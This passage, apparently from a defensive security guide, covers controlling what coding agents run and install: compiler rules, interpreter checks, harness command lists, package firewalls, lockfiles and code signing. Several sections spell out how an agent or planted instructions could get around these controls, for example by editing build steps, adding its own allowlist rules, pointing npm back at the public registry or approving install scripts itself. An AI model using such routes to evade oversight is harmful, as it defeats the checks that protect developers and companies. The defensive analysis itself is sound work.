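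North Pole Security's warning mentions only codesign, but lipo seems to have a similar weakness because it also writes finished programs into a new file. The linker is a better choice because it normally builds a program from compiled pieces, so it can't simply approve a finished program the way codesign can. An attacker could still supply precompiled pieces for the agent to link, but that takes more preparation.

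An administrator can also make the compiler rule conditional. North Pole Security's *Execution Rules* explains that Santa can evaluate a short expression each time a program starts and grant compiler status only if the conditions hold. For Workshop customers, the expression can check the chain of programs that launched this one. For example, a rule could give codesign compiler status when Xcode starts it, but only ordinary permission to run when the agent starts it. The agent might get around this by editing a project's build steps and having Xcode run them, so the condition makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

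Santa's rules can come from a central server, but administrators can also manage them on the Mac itself with the santactl command. An agent with enough privileges to add rules that way could allow its own code to run without using an approved compiler.

### When a compiler rule is worth having

A compiler rule for the linker still blocks most ready-made malware, because no approved tool on that machine wrote it. In a 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic wrote that allowlisting and its threat-detection software together block less sophisticated malware on company devices. It called these controls a key part of its security strategy.

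The rule also defeats planted instructions to download and run a precompiled program. An attacker who expects an allowlist can instead have the agent compile the program from source, and the rule will then allow it to run.

Santa also records what it approved, which helps after an incident. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest taking the hash of a malicious file found on one machine and searching the others for it. This works well for malware that spreads as identical copies, but less well for programs an agent compiled, because a small difference in the source or the tools gives the same malicious program a different hash on each machine. Investigators can still use Santa's record on the original machine to see which builds ran and when.

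Recent versions of Santa can make that record more useful. Since version 2026.9, Workshop customers have been able to label each run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and everything it starts. North Pole Security says each run can have its own label, so an investigator can tell the agent's programs from the developer's even though both use the same account.

A compiler rule is most useful on a laptop that a developer also uses for email and browsing. The realistic alternative there is often to exempt the developer from the allowlist, as Smart App Control does by switching itself off. A compiler rule keeps the protection against outside programs while the agent works, but it also approves builds that nobody has examined. Applying the rule only to the linker, and only on the machines that need it, limits these approvals.

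The case for allowlisting is weaker on a separate machine that only the agent uses. Nobody opens attachments there, and most of the new programs are the agent's own, which the compiler rule allows. Allowlisting would still block a finished program that the agent downloaded, which may be reason enough to keep it if it causes little trouble. But the damage a bad build could do depends almost entirely on which files, passwords and network connections the agent's programs can reach.

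## Scripts and shell commands that run through approved programs

A compiler rule covers only code that ends up in a program file. Much of what a coding agent writes is scripts and one-line commands, which run through approved interpreters instead. These accounted for 90 of the 400 starts in the session counted earlier.

### The script arrives as data

When an agent runs "python fix.py", it asks the operating system to start one program, Python. The enforcement software finds Python on the list and lets it load. Python then opens fix.py, reads the text and carries out the instructions. The kernel treats fix.py like any other file Python reads, such as an invoice.

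When someone passes a script to an interpreter, the ordinary checks in IPE, an allowlisting module in Linux, don't treat the script as executable code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* lists this among IPE's known limitations.

The result is different if the agent starts the script directly with "./fix.py". Linux then treats the script itself as the program and checks it before starting the interpreter, so a rule can block "./fix.py" while allowing "python fix.py", even though both commands run the same code.

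### How an interpreter can ask the kernel

Linux 6.14 introduced a way to close this gap, but it needs the interpreter's cooperation. Programs use a system call named execveat to ask the kernel to start another program. If the caller adds the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag, the kernel performs its checks and reports the result without starting anything. For "python fix.py", the sequence would be:

1. The kernel checks Python and starts it.
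2. Python opens fix.py and gets a handle to the open file.
3. Before interpreting any of it, Python passes the handle to the kernel with the flag. Using the handle instead of the filename means that nobody can swap in another file under the same name after the check.
4. The kernel reports whether it would allow the file to execute.
5. Python looks at two settings on its own process, called security bits, to decide whether to act on that result.

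Mickaël Salaün, who wrote the patches that became this feature, explains in *Script execution control* (2024) that the kernel checks the file's permissions, whether its storage volume allows execution, and the rules of any security module such as IPE.

If the first bit, SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE, is set, the interpreter should refuse any file that fails the check. If the second, SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE, is set, it should refuse code that someone types in or supplies on the command line, as with "python -c". It may still accept code redirected from a file if that file passes the check, but it should refuse code piped in from another program, because the kernel cannot reliably determine where that code came from.

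According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, session managers, container runtimes or sandboxing tools can set these bits. Each bit has a lock to stop programs from clearing it. Because the bits belong to processes, a harness could in principle set them for the agent's commands without affecting the developer's terminal.

### Four settings for a coding agent

The two bits give four combinations, assuming every interpreter on the machine honors them:

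| Must script files pass the check? | Are typed and one-line commands refused? | Effect on a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Everything runs |
| Yes | No | Unapproved script files fail, but the same code can run as a one-line command |
| No | Yes | Script files run, but one-line commands fail |
| Yes | Yes | Only approved script files run |

The first combination is the default and restricts nothing. According to the documentation, interpreters should still perform the check and ignore the result, so that administrators can log the requests. The log would help administrators inventory an agent's work, because it could show which script Python ran.

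The second combination is meant for people who might run a malicious script by accident, described in the Linux kernel documentation as "trusted (and not fooled) users". A coding agent fooled by planted instructions can put the contents of a blocked script on the command line instead.

The third combination would make the agent save its code to a file before running it, which would at least leave something to inspect. It would also break most harnesses, because a shell that honored the second bit would refuse any command passed to it as text, even a harmless one such as listing a folder. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that all of them pass approved commands to a shell this way.

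With both bits set, the agent could still use the compiler and any approved scripts, but it could not run a script it had just written or edited. That rules out much ordinary programming. This combination is designed for system services, and it might suit an agent that only reviews code with a fixed set of tools.

### Why no file can be both writable and executable

The interpreter uses the check to find out whether the kernel would execute a file. On an ordinary Linux machine, that may depend on little more than a permission setting, which the file's owner can change. The rule would then fail because an agent could write a script, mark it as executable and pass the check without anyone's help.

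The documentation therefore recommends a "write xor execute" policy, under which nobody can both change a file and execute it. An administrator might keep approved scripts on a read-only volume and put the agent's project on a volume that doesn't allow execution. The agent could then edit anything in the project and run anything on the read-only volume, but it couldn't move code from one to the other.

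*Azure Linux with OS Guard* (Weston and Huruli, 2025) describes a Linux system that Microsoft built for running containers using this approach. The main system folder is read-only, and a signed hash lets the kernel detect tampering. IPE allows programs to run only from volumes protected this way.

The policy also solves a timing problem. An interpreter checks a script and then reads it, so another program with write access could change the contents in between. If nobody can write to an executable script, interpreters don't need a way to block changes while they use it. *Add O_DENY_WRITE* (Salaün, 2025) proposed a flag that would let them do this, but Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, rejected it. He argued that applications should do this work and that letting programs make arbitrary files unwritable would break other software. Salaün agreed that the flag wasn't a good approach.

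Other developers had doubts about the original check. Theodore Ts'o asked what attack it was supposed to stop, and Salaün gave the example of someone handing an arbitrary text file to a shell. Andy Lutomirski objected that the check doesn't specify which language the interpreter expects, so a file approved as a Python script might also pass when Bash runs it. His criticism seems fair, although the risk is small if the machine has only a few reviewed scripts.

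Write xor execute conflicts with a coding agent's job, which is to write files and run them. Some step has to switch each file from writable to executable. If the agent can trigger that step on its own, the policy no longer restrains it. If a person must do it each time, the agent spends most of its time waiting. The policy makes more sense for the tools and services around the agent than for the code it is working on.

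### Which interpreters have adopted it

Kernel support has advanced faster than interpreter support. The patches in *ipe: add script enforcement mechanism with AT_EXECVE_CHECK* (Huang, 2025) apply IPE's rules when an interpreter requests a check on a script. IPE's maintainer accepted them in November 2025. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which checks files against signed hashes, can use the same request. Developers of the openEuler Linux distribution have posted patches to bring the feature to an older kernel.

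These checks apply only to interpreters that request them, and existing interpreters don't do so automatically. Someone raised the idea with Python's developers in the forum thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, where they said the only other progress they had found was an open issue for Perl. A reply said that adding the checks to the standard version of Python was not currently being considered, partly because users would expect a level of security that the project lacked the staff to promise. The reply suggested audit hooks, which let an organization add its own checks to a custom build of Python.

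Weston and Huruli wrote in August 2025 that Microsoft's engineers were contributing kernel changes to support interpreters such as Bash and Python. In mid-2026, musl, a small C library, still lacked a function to make the underlying system call, execveat, easier for programs to use. Soss (2026) proposed one in *add execveat syscall wrapper*. The more common glibc library has had one since 2021.

CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux, used an earlier form of this approach for more than a decade, with modified versions of Bash, Perl, Python and Java. ChromeOS does something similar. In both cases, one organization controls the operating system and can modify the interpreters that come with it.

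A developer's machine is harder to control in this way. The agent can run unapproved code through any approved interpreter that doesn't perform the check, and many text editors, databases and build tools can also run small programs. If a compiler rule is in force, the agent could also compile its own interpreter. IPE's documentation recommends the module for fixed-function devices and describes its use in general-purpose computing as "a long-way off".

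### Windows limits unapproved scripts

On Windows, App Control for Business, formerly called Windows Defender Application Control, also relies on the program that runs a script, which Microsoft calls a script host, to enforce its policy on scripts. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, Windows may log a script as "blocked" even though the script host hasn't completely stopped it from running. An administrator who counts those log entries could overestimate how much the policy prevents.

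PowerShell is one of the script hosts that support App Control. It gives approved scripts the full language but runs unapproved ones in constrained language mode, which removes some of the more powerful features. For example, Microsoft says a constrained script can't create certain types of object or attach to another PowerShell session on the same machine.

An agent could still do some useful work in constrained language mode, so it is less drastic than Australia's ISM-1491, which bars ordinary users from PowerShell altogether. But an unapproved script can still use the remaining commands to do damage, such as deleting files the user is allowed to delete. The restrictions apply to PowerShell, so a separately installed Python interpreter would need its own support for App Control.

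Testing a policy on Windows can also affect the agent's work. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* warns that some script hosts block code or reduce its privileges even in audit mode. If the agent's scripts start failing during the audit, the administrator should check whether the script host is the cause before blaming the agent.

### Command lists inside the harness

Most coding agents also have another kind of list, which the harness applies before a command reaches the operating system. This list matches the text of the command instead of the program file, so it can distinguish "git status", which shows what has changed in a project, from "git push", which sends changes to another computer. An execution allowlist can't distinguish them because both commands run the same approved program.

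In Anthropic's Claude Code, an allow rule lets a command run without the user's approval, an ask rule requires approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If a developer allows all Git commands but adds an ask rule for "git push", the agent can run "git status" freely but needs approval to push.

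In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, even a more specific one, whereas Santa applies the most specific matching rule. A developer who wants an exception in Claude Code has to narrow the deny rule. This is less flexible, but it prevents a carelessly broad allow rule from overriding a deny rule.

WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes three ways of matching commands in CodeBuddy, another coding agent:

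| Type of match | Example of a rule | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | npm run build | Only that command |
| Prefix | git:* | Any Git command, including "git push origin main" |
| Wildcard | npm run * | "npm run build" and the project's other npm scripts |

An agent often joins several commands on one line. CodeBuddy splits the line into separate commands and checks each one. A deny or ask rule applies if any command matches it. The line should be approved only if every command in it is allowed, since a harmless command can be joined to a harmful one.

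OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for permission and confinement. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, "approval_policy" determines when the agent must ask, and "sandbox_mode" determines which files and network connections it can reach. This separation is useful in any product because a person can approve a command without meaning to give it access to the whole machine.

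Writing a detailed allowlist can take more work than it saves. In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a Claude Code user describes writing more than 80 patterns and spending a week trying different punctuation, but still getting approval prompts. The user eventually replaced the patterns with one broad permission. According to its current documentation, Claude Code checks each part of a combined command separately, which may prevent some of these prompts.

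One of the user's patterns allowed any command beginning with "python". Python can delete files, download programs and start other software, so this pattern made most of the restrictions in the others ineffective. An administrator can easily miss this when reading a list rule by rule. They should also look for the most powerful command the list allows and ask what the agent could do with that command alone.

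### What approving "run the tests" approves

Build and test commands have the same problem, though it is less obvious. A developer who allows "npm test" approves the text of the command, but the project's files determine what it does. The agent can edit those files, so the same command may be harmless when the developer approves it and do something quite different later.

Saved approvals make this worse. According to Anthropic, when a user tells Claude Code not to ask about a shell command again, the approval is permanent for that command in that project folder, while permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. A test command can therefore stay approved after all the tests it originally ran have been replaced.

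Tests run the program under development, so even an unchanged test file will run whatever code the agent has just written. Requiring approval whenever the agent edits a build file would therefore catch only some changes. Commands that install packages raise a similar problem with code written by strangers, which the next section covers.

The harness also doesn't check programs that a command starts. If the agent runs a build that starts 30 compilers and a small server, the harness checks only the build command. The build tool starts the other programs through the operating system, so the harness never applies a deny rule for any of them.

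A guide from the University of Vermont distinguishes Claude Code's permission rules from its sandbox. Claude Code checks the permission rules within its own process before using a tool. The operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox, which applies to shell commands and all the programs they start. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, so a team that wants to keep a file private has to block access to it in both the permission rules and the sandbox settings.

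An execution allowlist can catch some programs that a check on the agent's requests misses, because the operating system checks every new program, even one started by another program. But the allowlist can't distinguish a harmless Git command from a risky one. A team can use both to check the agent's requests and the program files behind them, although code that runs inside an approved interpreter can still escape both checks.

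### Interpreting a command only once

The harness may misjudge a command even when the text contains all the information needed to judge it. The harness parses the text to decide whether to allow the command, then passes the same text to a shell, which interprets it separately. Li found that the checkers in all eight agents approved some commands whose effects broke the policy.

Li's proposed fix, ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation. It translates the command into a plan that lists each program to start, its arguments, and where its output should go. ShellPlan accepts only part of Bash, and if it can't translate a command, it passes the command to a person. It checks each plan against the policy and against descriptions of how each program may behave. These descriptions cover 20 common utilities and list the acceptable arguments instead of trying to list every dangerous one.

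If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs without a shell. It fills in variables and lists of matching files in some arguments only at this stage, so it checks those arguments again. Passing these checks never loosens the operating system's sandbox. A harness built this way would avoid the conflict with Linux's second security bit, since it wouldn't need to give a shell any text.

Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it approved. Li also proves limits on which files and programs a plan can affect, assuming that the 20 utilities behave as described and that the software outside the project is trustworthy. The second proof doesn't cover npm, pytest or make, because they run the project's code.

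Li tested ShellPlan by replaying recorded sessions of agents fixing bugs in real projects, under a read-only policy that also allowed pytest. Of the 398 commands ShellPlan admitted, 44 had effects that the policy prohibited, all caused by pytest. ShellPlan had run exactly the commands it approved, but approving pytest also allowed whatever the tests did.

ShellPlan also refuses some harmless commands. In one set of recorded sessions, it allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps, or about 75%. In a smaller set from another agent, it allowed none of 108, because every command began by changing folders, which ShellPlan didn't support. Supporting folder changes and one missing utility would remove most of these refusals.

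In a live test with ten AI models, none of the 90 attack attempts succeeded with ShellPlan, while 62 succeeded without any check. The six most capable models completed all 36 of their standard programming tasks. The four smaller models had more trouble rewriting commands that ShellPlan refused, and they completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks, down from 33 without the check.

### Who answers the prompt

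When no rule settles the matter, many harnesses ask the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would cover. For some commands that can start other programs or delete files, it offers only one-time approval. This keeps users from approving more than they have seen, though only with respect to the text of the command.

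Prompts lose their value when there are too many. The slides from the University of Texas at Austin call this prompt fatigue and recommend configuring the rules deliberately instead of clicking through requests. The Claude Code user with 80 patterns ended up at the other extreme, with a broad allowance that triggered far fewer prompts.

The share of prompts that people accept is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. Suppose one command in 500 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would accept 99.8% of the commands, and someone who never read a prompt would accept 100%. To tell the two apart, a company would have to mix harmful-looking test commands into the real ones and count how many its developers refuse. This would take little effort, and the company would learn more from it than from a log of approvals.

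Some harnesses now ask a second AI model, called a classifier, to make the decision. It doesn't get tired and can judge commands that no rule anticipated. Li's live test included a general-purpose language model in this role:

| Who or what checks the commands | Attacks that succeeded, out of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, out of 100 | Typical delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62 | 93 | None |
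| A language model | 6 | 87 | About 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | About a thousandth of a second |

The language model stopped most attacks and interfered with less legitimate work than ShellPlan did. But 6 of the 90 attack attempts succeeded, or about one in 15. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The test used only one model and nine attack tasks, so a purpose-built classifier could do much better, or a determined attacker could do more damage. The test also didn't include a human approver, so it doesn't show whether the model was better or worse than a person.

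A classifier that is given only the command "npm test" can't tell what the tests do, and neither can a person reading the same command. Giving the classifier the project's files would help, but those files could contain text written to mislead it.

### Using a command list to prevent accidents

A command list is good at catching mistakes that an execution allowlist can't, such as an agent using an approved program to delete the wrong folder. If the list requires the developer to approve every deletion, they may notice the wrong folder's name in the request. The list can also require approval for commands that publish a package or change a live database, which are rare enough in most projects that a person can read each request carefully.

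An allowlist of commands saves people from approving routine work. Commands that only read the project can run without a prompt. Build and test commands can go on the list too, as long as they run in a sandbox whose limits the team would accept for any code.

When ShellPlan refused a command during a harmless task, the agent rewrote the command in 38 of 54 runs. Developers usually want this, since the first version may only have used unsupported syntax. But an agent that treats every refusal as a syntax problem may also look for another way to delete a folder after a rule blocks the deletion, so the error message should include instructions on when to stop and ask. If an action must never happen, the team should remove the access the agent would need to do it instead of relying on a deny rule.

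## Deciding which packages the agent may install

A command such as "npm install" can pass every check described so far and still download code that nobody at the company has read. npm is on the allowlist because it is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and Node.js, which runs the code npm downloads, is on it too. To control that code, someone has to decide which packages npm may install.

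### What happens during an install

Suppose an agent runs "npm install axios" to add axios, a widely used library for making web requests.

| Step | What npm does | Can unreviewed code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the name | Looks up "axios" in the registry, the public server that stores packages | No |
| Choose a version | Normally takes the newest version the project accepts | No |
| Find dependencies | Repeats both steps for every package axios needs, and for every package those need | Sometimes, if a dependency comes from a Git repository |
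| Download | Fetches the files and unpacks them | No |
| Run install scripts | Runs any setup code the packages contain | Yes, unless scripts are off |
| Load the package (after the install) | Nothing; the project's program or tests load it | Yes |

A package fetched from a Git repository could run code even with install scripts off, because it could include a settings file that replaced the Git program. GitHub, which owns npm and runs its registry, describes this exception in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

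Python's installer, pip, can run a package's setup code during installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. A person who approves one package by name is therefore also approving a lot of code they were never shown.

### Package names that models invent

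The agent supplies the name of the package to install, and language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting.

The main baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, half about Python and half about JavaScript. Churilov extracted the package names from install commands and import statements, checked them against the live registries using two methods, and repeated the check at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented if the package did not exist when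 the model wrote the answer.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini does well in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The best of these models performs about as well as the best model of 2024. Small models that a team might run on its own computers can be far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 39.2% across four programming languages for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters.

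All five models Churilov tested generated the same 104 names of nonexistent packages, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. But attackers don't seem to be registering many such names. Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months, and Churilov could link only one of those to malware. If 4% of package mentions are invented and 1% of invented names are registered, about one mention in 2,500 would lead to such a package, and most of those may be harmless. This estimate excludes names that had already hosted malware. The models suggested at least 23 of these, but the registries had removed the malware.

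These figures describe models answering questions, and Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, but it gets no such error if somebody has already registered the name. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI, Python's registry, as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

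Agents appear to be worse at spotting untrusted package sources than suspicious package names. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of harness and model on projects whose setup instructions pointed to unsafe packages. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings, but nearly always installed from an untrusted registry if the instructions named one. The same model could catch an attack in one harness and miss it in another. A fixed check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the model.

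### An internal registry of approved packages

The strictest option is a registry that the company runs itself and fills only with approved packages. If the agent requests a package that isn't in the registry, whether it made up the name or got it from planted instructions, the registry has nothing to send.

Reviewing packages takes work because it has to cover dependencies and new versions too. Some companies automate part of the review. Figma, for example, automatically looks up hashes for about 200 chosen packages. It takes less work to let the agent use the public registry and filter the packages that come from it. In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of such a filter, called a package firewall, which can reject npm packages that are too new or have known malware or vulnerabilities. Users can request an exception if it blocks a package by mistake.

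A filter could refuse package versions with publicly known vulnerabilities, whether an agent or a person chose them. Agents seem to choose such versions somewhat more often. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version was already available in 87% of the agents' cases. The comparison between agents and humans is rough because the humans may have been doing different tasks.

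An internal registry or a filter restricts the agent only if the agent can't bypass it. GitHub's firewall covers only machines configured to use it, and an agent that can edit npm's settings could point npm back at the public registry. The network therefore has to block the public registry as well. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a network allowlist that can include an internal registry. An organization can stop project administrators from adding to the allowlist.

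### Lockfiles

A lockfile lists every package a project uses, including dependencies of dependencies, with an exact version and usually a hash. The command "npm ci" installs exactly what the lockfile lists, and npm rejects any download whose hash doesn't match. pip has a similar hash-checking mode. Fixing the versions stops an install from picking up a newer release, and checking the hashes detects files that were changed after the team approved them.

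If the agent runs "npm install" with the name of a new package, npm downloads the package and writes its hash into the lockfile. The next hash check will pass because the hash came from that same download. A lockfile the agent can edit therefore doesn't limit which packages the agent can install.

The lockfile is still useful as a record, because a colleague who reviews the agent's work can see an unfamiliar package in it and reject the change before it reaches anyone else. By then, though, the package may already have run on the agent's machine. To make the lockfile limit what the agent can install, the team has to keep the approved copy where the agent can't write and let the agent install only from that copy.

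### A minimum age for releases

A package manager can also ignore recently published versions, which gives other people time to discover malicious ones. In the blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten attacks that used packages and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. A seven-day delay would have blocked most of them without the company having to review any packages.

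Most JavaScript and Python package managers now offer a minimum release age setting, which blocks package versions published too recently. pnpm, an alternative to npm, has applied a 24-hour delay by default since version 11, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. npm has had the option since February 2026, but it is off by default, according to stephane-robert.info.

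Sophisticated attackers can wait out the delay, an objection that Socket reports, but their package then has to go unnoticed the whole time while security companies scan new releases. The delay protects much less against slopsquatting, because the attacker may have registered the name months earlier.

The setting that delays new package versions often sits in a project file or command option, so an agent may be able to change it. Bundler, a package manager for Ruby, also skips the delay for versions already in the lockfile, so an agent that can edit the lockfile can get around it. Applying the delay on the server is safer. The Ruby package server gem.coop applies a 48-hour delay, and GitHub's package firewall has a configurable one.

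### What the registries changed in 2026

The biggest change is that npm version 12 runs dependencies' install scripts only if the project allows it, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. Until July, "npm install" ran the scripts of every dependency by default, however indirect. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) quotes GitHub calling these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem". Version 12 also refuses packages from Git repositories and other web addresses by default.

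Some packages need to run a script, often to compile part of themselves for the machine they are on. A developer can list the scripts awaiting approval and approve trusted ones with "npm approve-scripts", which saves the approvals in package.json, the file that describes the project. Coding agents routinely edit package.json, so an agent whose build fails because npm skipped a script may well approve the script itself, and planted instructions could lead it to do the same. Trent (2026) adds in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that npm normally skips an unapproved script with only a warning, although a stricter setting makes the install fail.

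Switching scripts off also does not prevent the last step in the table. If the agent installs a package and then runs project tests that load it, the package's code runs when the tests load it.

Other changes make it harder to publish a malicious version, and the agent can't undo them. Since May, package maintainers on npm have been able to require that a person approve each release with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Around January 2027, GitHub plans to stop allowing direct releases with tokens that bypass this step. In July, according to Trent, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, so someone who steals a maintainer's credentials can no longer add a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for months.

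### A queue for new packages

If the agent needs a package that isn't approved, it can file a request and work on something else while a person decides. Whether this is practical depends on how often agents ask. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) added a new dependency. At that rate, a team whose agents open 200 pull requests a week would get two or three package requests a week.

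That estimate may be too optimistic. Singla and colleagues used a related collection of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and their figures imply about 24,000 added dependencies. Some pull requests add many packages at once, but the two groups of researchers are probably also counting different things. Neither study covers packages that an agent installed, tried and removed before proposing its changes. A team can get a better estimate from its own audit log.

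### The axios attack, hour by hour

In March 2026, an attacker used a fake online meeting to trick the lead maintainer of axios into installing malware, then used the maintainer's npm credentials to publish malicious versions. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's timeline, and Endor Labs' *npm axios compromise* adds the release time of the malicious dependency. All times are UTC.

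| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 23:59 | The attacker publishes plain-crypto-js 4.2.1, which contains the malware |
| March 31, 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1, which depends on it |
| About 01:00 | Outsiders detect the attack, and the attacker deletes their reports |
| 03:15 | npm removes the malicious versions of axios |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

SafeDep's *axios Compromised* shows that the attacker added plain-crypto-js as a dependency of axios without changing axios's own source files. According to *axios npm supply chain compromise* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026), that package downloaded and ran a program for controlling the machine remotely as soon as someone installed it. Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* reports that this took 15 seconds and that the malware searched for passwords and keys.

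Suppose an agent ran "npm install" at 02:00 on March 31, in a project with no lockfile that accepted axios 1.14.0 or any later 1.x version. npm would have chosen 1.14.1, then 99 minutes old. Each control, added on its own, would have had this effect:

| Control | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|
| Internal registry with reviewed versions | Yes, unless a reviewer had approved 1.14.1 that night |
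| Internal registry that copies new versions automatically | No |
| Lockfile listing 1.14.0, which the agent can't edit | Yes |
| Lockfile listing 1.14.0, which the agent can edit | Only if the agent didn't update axios |
| Minimum age of 24 hours | Yes |
| Install scripts off | Yes, although the malicious package would still have been on the disk |
| Queue for packages the agent adds by name | No, because the project already used axios |
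| Queue that also covers dependencies of dependencies | Yes, if the reviewer rejected plain-crypto-js |

A rule that packages must be at least two hours old would have allowed axios 1.14.1 at 02:21, 54 minutes before npm removed it. Switching off install scripts works unusually well against this attack because the axios code never used plain-crypto-js. If the attacker had put the malware in the axios source code, it would have run the first time the agent tested the project, even with install scripts off.

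### When the new release is an urgent fix

A minimum age also delays good releases. If a library's maintainers publish a fix for a serious vulnerability, a project with a seven-day rule can't install it until a week after its release. During that week, the project remains exposed, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the fixed version with the old one.

Most tools therefore allow exceptions to the delay. GitHub says Dependabot, its service for proposing package updates, waits three days before proposing an ordinary new version but proposes security fixes immediately. Bundler users can set the delay to zero for one command. Hex, a package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay automatically if the package version a project currently uses has a published security warning.

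Each of these exceptions can also let in a bad release. If an attacker takes over a package just after someone publishes a warning about it, Hex's exception could admit the attacker's version along with the real fix. An agent that can set the delay to zero can do so whenever it reads on a web page that an update is urgent.

Under a narrower exception, a person checks the warning and uses the internal registry to approve, by hash, only the version that fixes the flaw. The delay still applies to every other release, including any new dependencies of the fixed version that nobody has approved. Approval may take only a few minutes, but serious vulnerabilities are also disclosed on weekends, so a company with a seven-day delay needs someone on call who can make the exception.

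## Signing software that an agent has built

A company can approve a package by its hash because the file doesn't change until the next release. An agent's builds change every few minutes, so they are better suited to a signature rule, which can cover programs that don't exist yet. How well the rule protects the machine depends on who can use the signing key and what they check before signing.

### How code signing works

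Code signing uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Suppose a company signs the invoice reader:

1. A certificate authority confirms the company's identity and issues a certificate that ties its name to its public key.
2. The signing tool computes a hash of the program and uses the private key to turn it into a signature.
3. On the user's machine, the enforcement software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
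4. The software checks that the certificate traces back to a root, which is a top-level key the machine already trusts.
5. The allowlist looks for a rule that approves this signer.

According to *All About Code Signing*, the signature on a Mac covers a tree of hashes computed from each page of the program, its accompanying files and the special permissions it requests.

*Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a NIST white paper (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), explains that a signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed. The paper recommends that organizations review code before signing it, but a signature is valid whether or not anyone reviewed the code. If a company signs malware by mistake, the malware passes every step above.

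### A key in the agent's workspace

The simplest arrangement is to store the private key in a file the agent can read and have the build script sign each program. All 40 builds in the invoice example would then run without interrupting anyone.

A valid signature would show only that someone or something with access to the signing key had signed the program. This could be the agent, the developer or a package the agent had installed. The malware in the axios attack searched for keys, so installing it once could have sent the signing key to the attacker.

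Someone who copies the signing key can sign programs on their own computer, where the company's logs don't record it. The company might learn of the theft only by finding a signed program that nobody at the company had built, and few people could recognize one among 40 new builds an hour. Storing the key in certified hardware helps because, according to the certificate company DigiCert, these devices don't let anyone export the private key. An agent that can send files to the device can still get them signed, but the signing has to happen on that device, where a log can record it.

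### A key behind a fingerprint prompt

The developer can instead keep the key in hardware that signs only after a fingerprint or a touch. The agent can't provide either, so a valid signature shows that a person physically approved a request, though not that they knew what they were signing. The prompt may show only a filename the agent chose, and even if it also shows a hash, nobody can tell from the hash whether it belongs to the right program.

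Misuse would show up as a prompt the developer didn't expect. An agent following planted instructions could hide it by making the request when the developer expects a legitimate one. Some signing tools keep an approval valid for a few minutes, during which the agent could sign other files, so it is safer to switch that feature off.

Because of prompt fatigue, this arrangement works better for the few builds that leave the agent's machine than for all 40 in an hour.

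### A signing service with conditions

A signing service keeps the key on a separate system and signs only the files that meet its conditions. Cooper and colleagues recommend storing the key in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. They also recommend keeping a list of who may submit code for each project and not letting the people who run the service submit code. They suggest considering whether two people should have to approve each request.

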